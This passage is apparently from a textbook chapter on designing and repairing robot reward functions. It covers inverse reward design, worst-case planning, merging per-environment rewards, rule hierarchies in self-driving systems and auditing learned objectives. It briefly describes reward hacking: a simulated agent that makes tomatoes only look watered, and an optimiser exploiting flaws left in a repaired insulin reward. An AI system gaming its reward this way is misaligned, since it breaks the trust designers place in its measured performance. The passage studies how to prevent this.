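5. It picks the path whose worst score is best, and goes round.

The last step matters because uncertainty alone doesn't make a robot careful. For example, the rover might assign a 95% probability to water carrying no penalty and a 5% probability to a penalty of 50 per metre.

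| Cost of water per metre | Direct route (10 m of grass, 2 m of water) | Detour (16 m of grass) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16 |
| 50 | 110 | 16 |
| Average | 15 | 16 |

A rover that minimises the average cost drives into the pond. One that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole path. The robot has only a limited sample of weights, and that sample may not include a single set that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, since adding a constant to a feature can change which path has the best worst score. One option is to give the starting position a reward of zero under every set of weights, so that the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure about everything else.

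Inverse Reward Design tested its method on simulated grid maps. The designer wrote a reward for a map that was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot then used it on a new map where lava covered 5% of the cells. In another version, two sensors agreed about the terrain on the designer's map, but on the new map lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that took the written reward literally could head for the lava, while a cautious robot using the paper's method went to a target on which both sensors agreed. The cautious robot also avoided lava when it had only 50 raw numbers per cell and no separate measurement for lava. All the methods did much worse when the reward relied on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and the target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

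These experiments used rewards that no person wrote, so they show only that the inference works if the model of the designer is right. That model is easy to doubt because it treats mistakes as random, whereas most of the experts Booth and colleagues studied made the same mistake of judging states one at a time. A robot given a layout with distant food, and the reward that made endless drinking the best behaviour there, would have concluded that the designer wanted it to drink forever.

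A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that are harmless or useful. The rover would avoid a new gravel track as firmly as a pond, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold. They expect that the robot will have to ask the designer about unfamiliar things. The method also takes a lot of computation, because to calculate Z(w) the robot must solve a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. A shortcut is to act as if the designer had given β demonstrations of the behaviour that the written reward produces, and run the maximum-entropy method on them. Either way, the true reward has to be among those the robot considers, which is unlikely if the available features describe the terrain badly.

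### A separate reward for each place

The assumption that a written reward works where the designer tested it is easier to satisfy if it has to work in only one place. Engineers usually tune a single reward for all their test environments, and a change that fixes one can break another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a different reward for each environment and had a program merge them. The program multiplies together the probabilities from inverse reward design:

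P(w given all the written rewards) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ given w) × P(w̃₂ given w) × …

Suppose an engineer writes w = 1 for the rover's first field, where it should drive through the bushes, and w = 5 for the second, where it should go round them. Neither weight works in both fields, and with their average, 3, the two routes score the same in the first. But the program uses the behaviour each reward produces rather than the weights.

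| True w | First field: reward favours straight | Second field: reward favours detour | Probability after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 12% | 13% |
| 2 | 88% | 88% | 85% |
| 5 | 2% | almost 100% | 2% |

This assumes that the three values were equally likely beforehand, that β is 1, and that the engineer chose between two rewards in each field, one for each path. The average weight after merging is about 1.9, which gives the right path in both fields.

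Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to keep clear of a person and a vase. Participants adjusted the weights with sliders. Across the two studies, compared with writing a single reward for all the environments, writing separate rewards took 51% less time on average, and the merged reward lost 70% less true reward in new environments. Part of the benefit could have come from the inference rather than from dividing the work, so the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the single rewards, but the merged rewards still did better.

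In further grid studies, dividing the work helped most when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. Maps with two kinds had only trivial trade-offs, and maps with all five were each as hard as the whole problem. The saving in time was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

The participants could see the path they were supposed to produce, so the studies measured how well people express a known goal in numbers. An engineer who doesn't know which path is best has a harder job. The method reduces wrong trade-offs, but it offers little protection against terrain that appears on none of the maps, because Ratner and colleagues planned with the average weights, as in the bottom row of the pond table.

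### Searching for places where the reward fails

Somebody still has to choose the test environments. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, had a program choose them:

1. The designer writes a reward for a few environments.
2. The program uses inverse reward design to list plausible sets of true weights.
3. It samples candidate environments and works out the best behaviour in each under each set of weights.
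4. It shows the designer the environment in which a new reward should reveal the most about the true weights.
5. The designer revises the reward, and the process repeats.

Rover weights of 1.6 and 2.9 passed the same tests but led to different paths in the field with a 14 m detour. The program would therefore choose that field over one where both weights give the same path.

He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane, with a reward made of six features. They compared their method with choosing environments at random and with choosing those where cars and traffic cones were closest. With simulated designers, their method found better rewards than both. Some of its most useful environments looked easy, including a nearly empty road where the current reward led to a crash. Crowded roads were less useful, probably because earlier revisions of the reward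 had already dealt with them.

In a study with 14 robotics experts, the method also led to the fewest violations of seven rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. All the experts came from the researchers' own university, and the study produced only 36 reward designs.

This addresses the problem of objectives that pass the tests and fail elsewhere, but only for environments the simulator can produce. If none of its fields has a pond, the program will never show one. If a designer spots something new and adds a feature for it, the program has to reinterpret all the earlier rewards with that feature included. Even without new features, the search takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 sets of weights and 100 candidate environments, for example, each round requires solving 100,000 planning problems.

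### A learned correction to a written reward

A designer who sees the rover drive into a pond may know that this is wrong without knowing what number to change. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction from comparisons:

new reward = written reward + correction

One method starts with a hand-written reward and learns a correction to it from people. It trains a policy on the current reward, and people compare the policy's runs with those of a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few human examples. A neural network learns the correction from their answers, and the process repeats. Because the policy is trained to score well, its runs tend to show which behaviour the reward overrates.

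Comparisons alone don't determine where to make the correction. Suppose the written objective gives a wet route a score of −10 and a dry one a score of −16, and the owners prefer the dry one. The program could lower the score for water or raise the score for grass, but raising the score for grass would upset the balance between grass and bushes, which was already right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore penalise corrections to both runs if the written reward already ranked them correctly, and to the preferred run if it didn't. The second penalty steers the program towards lowering the score of the run people didn't prefer. Both penalties shrink over time, in case the written reward was wrong in some other way.

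The experiments covered the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks described earlier, and a small grid where an agent waters tomatoes but can make them all look watered by visiting a sprinkler. The method matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a reward from comparisons alone and keeping the policy close to the reference. It usually needed far fewer comparisons than learning from scratch, and it still worked when the reference policy was random.

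A program that knew the true reward gave all the answers, whereas real owners might not notice that a tomato only looks watered. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the patient worse off, so the correction had not removed every flaw that an optimiser could exploit. The correction is also a learned function, so it can fail on new objects and places as other learned rewards do. The repair by Luo and colleagues does the reverse, using a written rule to correct a learned score. It puts other objects back before a reward model scores an attempt.

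### Fixed rules with learned preferences beneath them

If a correction depends on people's answers, later answers can undo it. For the most serious failures, engineers may prefer a rule that no amount of data can change. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), for example, describes self-driving trucks with clear road rules, such as stopping at red lights, that engineers write into the system as "invariants". The trucks learn from expert drivers how to behave within those rules.

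Urmson (2024) argues in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* that a system that only imitates people will roll through stop signs, because people often do. Engineers could patch each fault like this, but the patches would soon become impossible to maintain. But he also notes that no traffic code specifies how quickly to slow down when another driver cuts in, so it makes sense to learn that from people.

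According to Bagnell, Aurora enforces some requirements when the system proposes behaviours, by considering only paths that the truck can physically follow. It enforces more complicated ones when it ranks the proposals, such as the rule that the truck may not avoid one collision by causing another. Where demonstrations are missing or poor, people label simulated situations instead. Rules also depend on perception, since an engineer can forbid the truck from leaving the roadway only if the software has some representation of a roadway.

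Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar division, in which a separate layer of software on the car checks the trajectories that a learned model generates. Waymo doesn't list the checks. It reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers, but that figure covers the whole system. Neither Urmson nor Bagnell compares Aurora's trucks with and without the invariants. The companies' accounts are good evidence that engineers find the combination practical, but we can learn little from them about how much the rules contribute.

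A fixed rule can also be wrong. For example, PDM-Closed penalised using the oncoming lane even when crashed cars blocked the road. One answer is to rank the rules, so that a car may break a less important rule to obey a more important one. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it.

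Researchers have used a ranking of rules by importance, called a *rulebook*, to judge simulated drives. Each broken rule adds 2ᵐ to the car's error, where m is the number of less important rules. In one example, the penalties for four rules are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A collision adds 8, more than the other three combined, so a drive with a collision always has a higher error than one without. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that ordinary weighted sums correspond to giving every rule the same rank. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked relative to each other, such as the safety of property and the safety of animals.

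Ranking objectives still leaves some difficult choices. Chang and colleagues can score a car by its closest approach to another vehicle or by all the times it came too close, and the two scores can favour different drives. Chance is a bigger problem, because if avoiding collisions always outranks arriving, staying parked ranks above any drive with even a tiny risk of a crash. Engineers therefore still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

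*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) shows how to learn preferences without letting them override the requirements, which an expert writes as a logical formula. Each requirement gets a number that is positive if the robot meets it and negative if it doesn't. The program multiplies each number by a learned weight, which must be positive. Where all the requirements have to hold, it takes the smallest result as the score.

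Suppose the rover must stay out of a pond and arrive on time.

| Route | Distance from pond | Time to spare | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with distance weight at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 m | 2 min | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 m | 6 min | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 m into the pond | 10 min | −1 | −4 |

The learned weights determine whether the rover prefers A or B. A higher weight on distance favours B, because each metre then counts for more and the rover needs fewer. But route C's −1 stays negative under any positive weight, so the rover would never rank C above A or B, even if the owners always picked the fastest route. This also protects a safety rule that only a minority of people care about, which pooled preferences might not.

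In a small simulation, the program learned from five comparisons between a robot's paths, and reversing one answer changed the path it planned. In a second experiment, on Formula 1 races, Karagulle and colleagues wrote a formula about starting position, lap times, pit stops and other factors, and learned its weights from three past races at Monza. It put 85% of pairs of drivers in the 2025 race in the right order, counting those who didn't finish. Without the part about lap times, the formula ordered 90% of pairs correctly in the training races but only 65% in 2025. The learned weights had made up for the missing part only in the races they were learned from. Similarly, if the rover's formula had no requirement about ponds, route C would come first.

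### Auditing a learned objective

People can also write tests for an objective after it has been learned. Several of the checks that Knox and colleagues applied to driving rewards need only the scores of particular runs, so they work equally well on a neural network that nobody can interpret. An engineer can simulate a drive that ends in a crash and a car that stays parked, and see which gets the higher score. To look for missing features, the engineer can score two runs that differ in only one respect, such as whether the spoon at a patient's mouth is full. If the scores are the same, the objective can't take the food into account.

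A learned reward can pass the first comparison and still be unsafe. Suppose it gives 12 to a safe arrival, 2 to a parked car and −3 to a crash halfway. It correctly ranks the parked car above the crash, but by the same indifference calculation used for the hand-written rewards, it would favour driving even if the car crashed almost twice for every safe arrival.

If this calculation uses a reward learned from comparisons, the three runs should last equally long, because the comparisons may not have determined the reward for each extra step. The gaps between the scores may also reflect how often people agreed rather than how strongly they felt. A reassuring result could be an accident of how people answered, though an alarming one is still a good reason to investigate.

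Even a large set of tests can miss errors in an objective. If an objective badly overrated 1% of routes, 300 tests on random routes would miss all of them about 5% of the time. A planner that compared 500 routes would almost certainly find one. Engineers should therefore also test the runs that a robot finds when it optimises the objective. People have to watch some of these runs, because written tests catch only the failures that someone thought of in advance. He and Dragan's search found cars that passed all seven tests but narrowly avoided a collision, which experts rated as bad driving.

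The tests can also reject good behaviour. He and Dragan point out that slamming on the brakes is uncomfortable but justified when there is an accident ahead. This is one reason they used their seven rules only to evaluate the results, not in the reward. Another reason to keep some tests separate is that engineers who adjust an objective until it passes every test can overfit it to those tests, just as they can overfit it to a test field.
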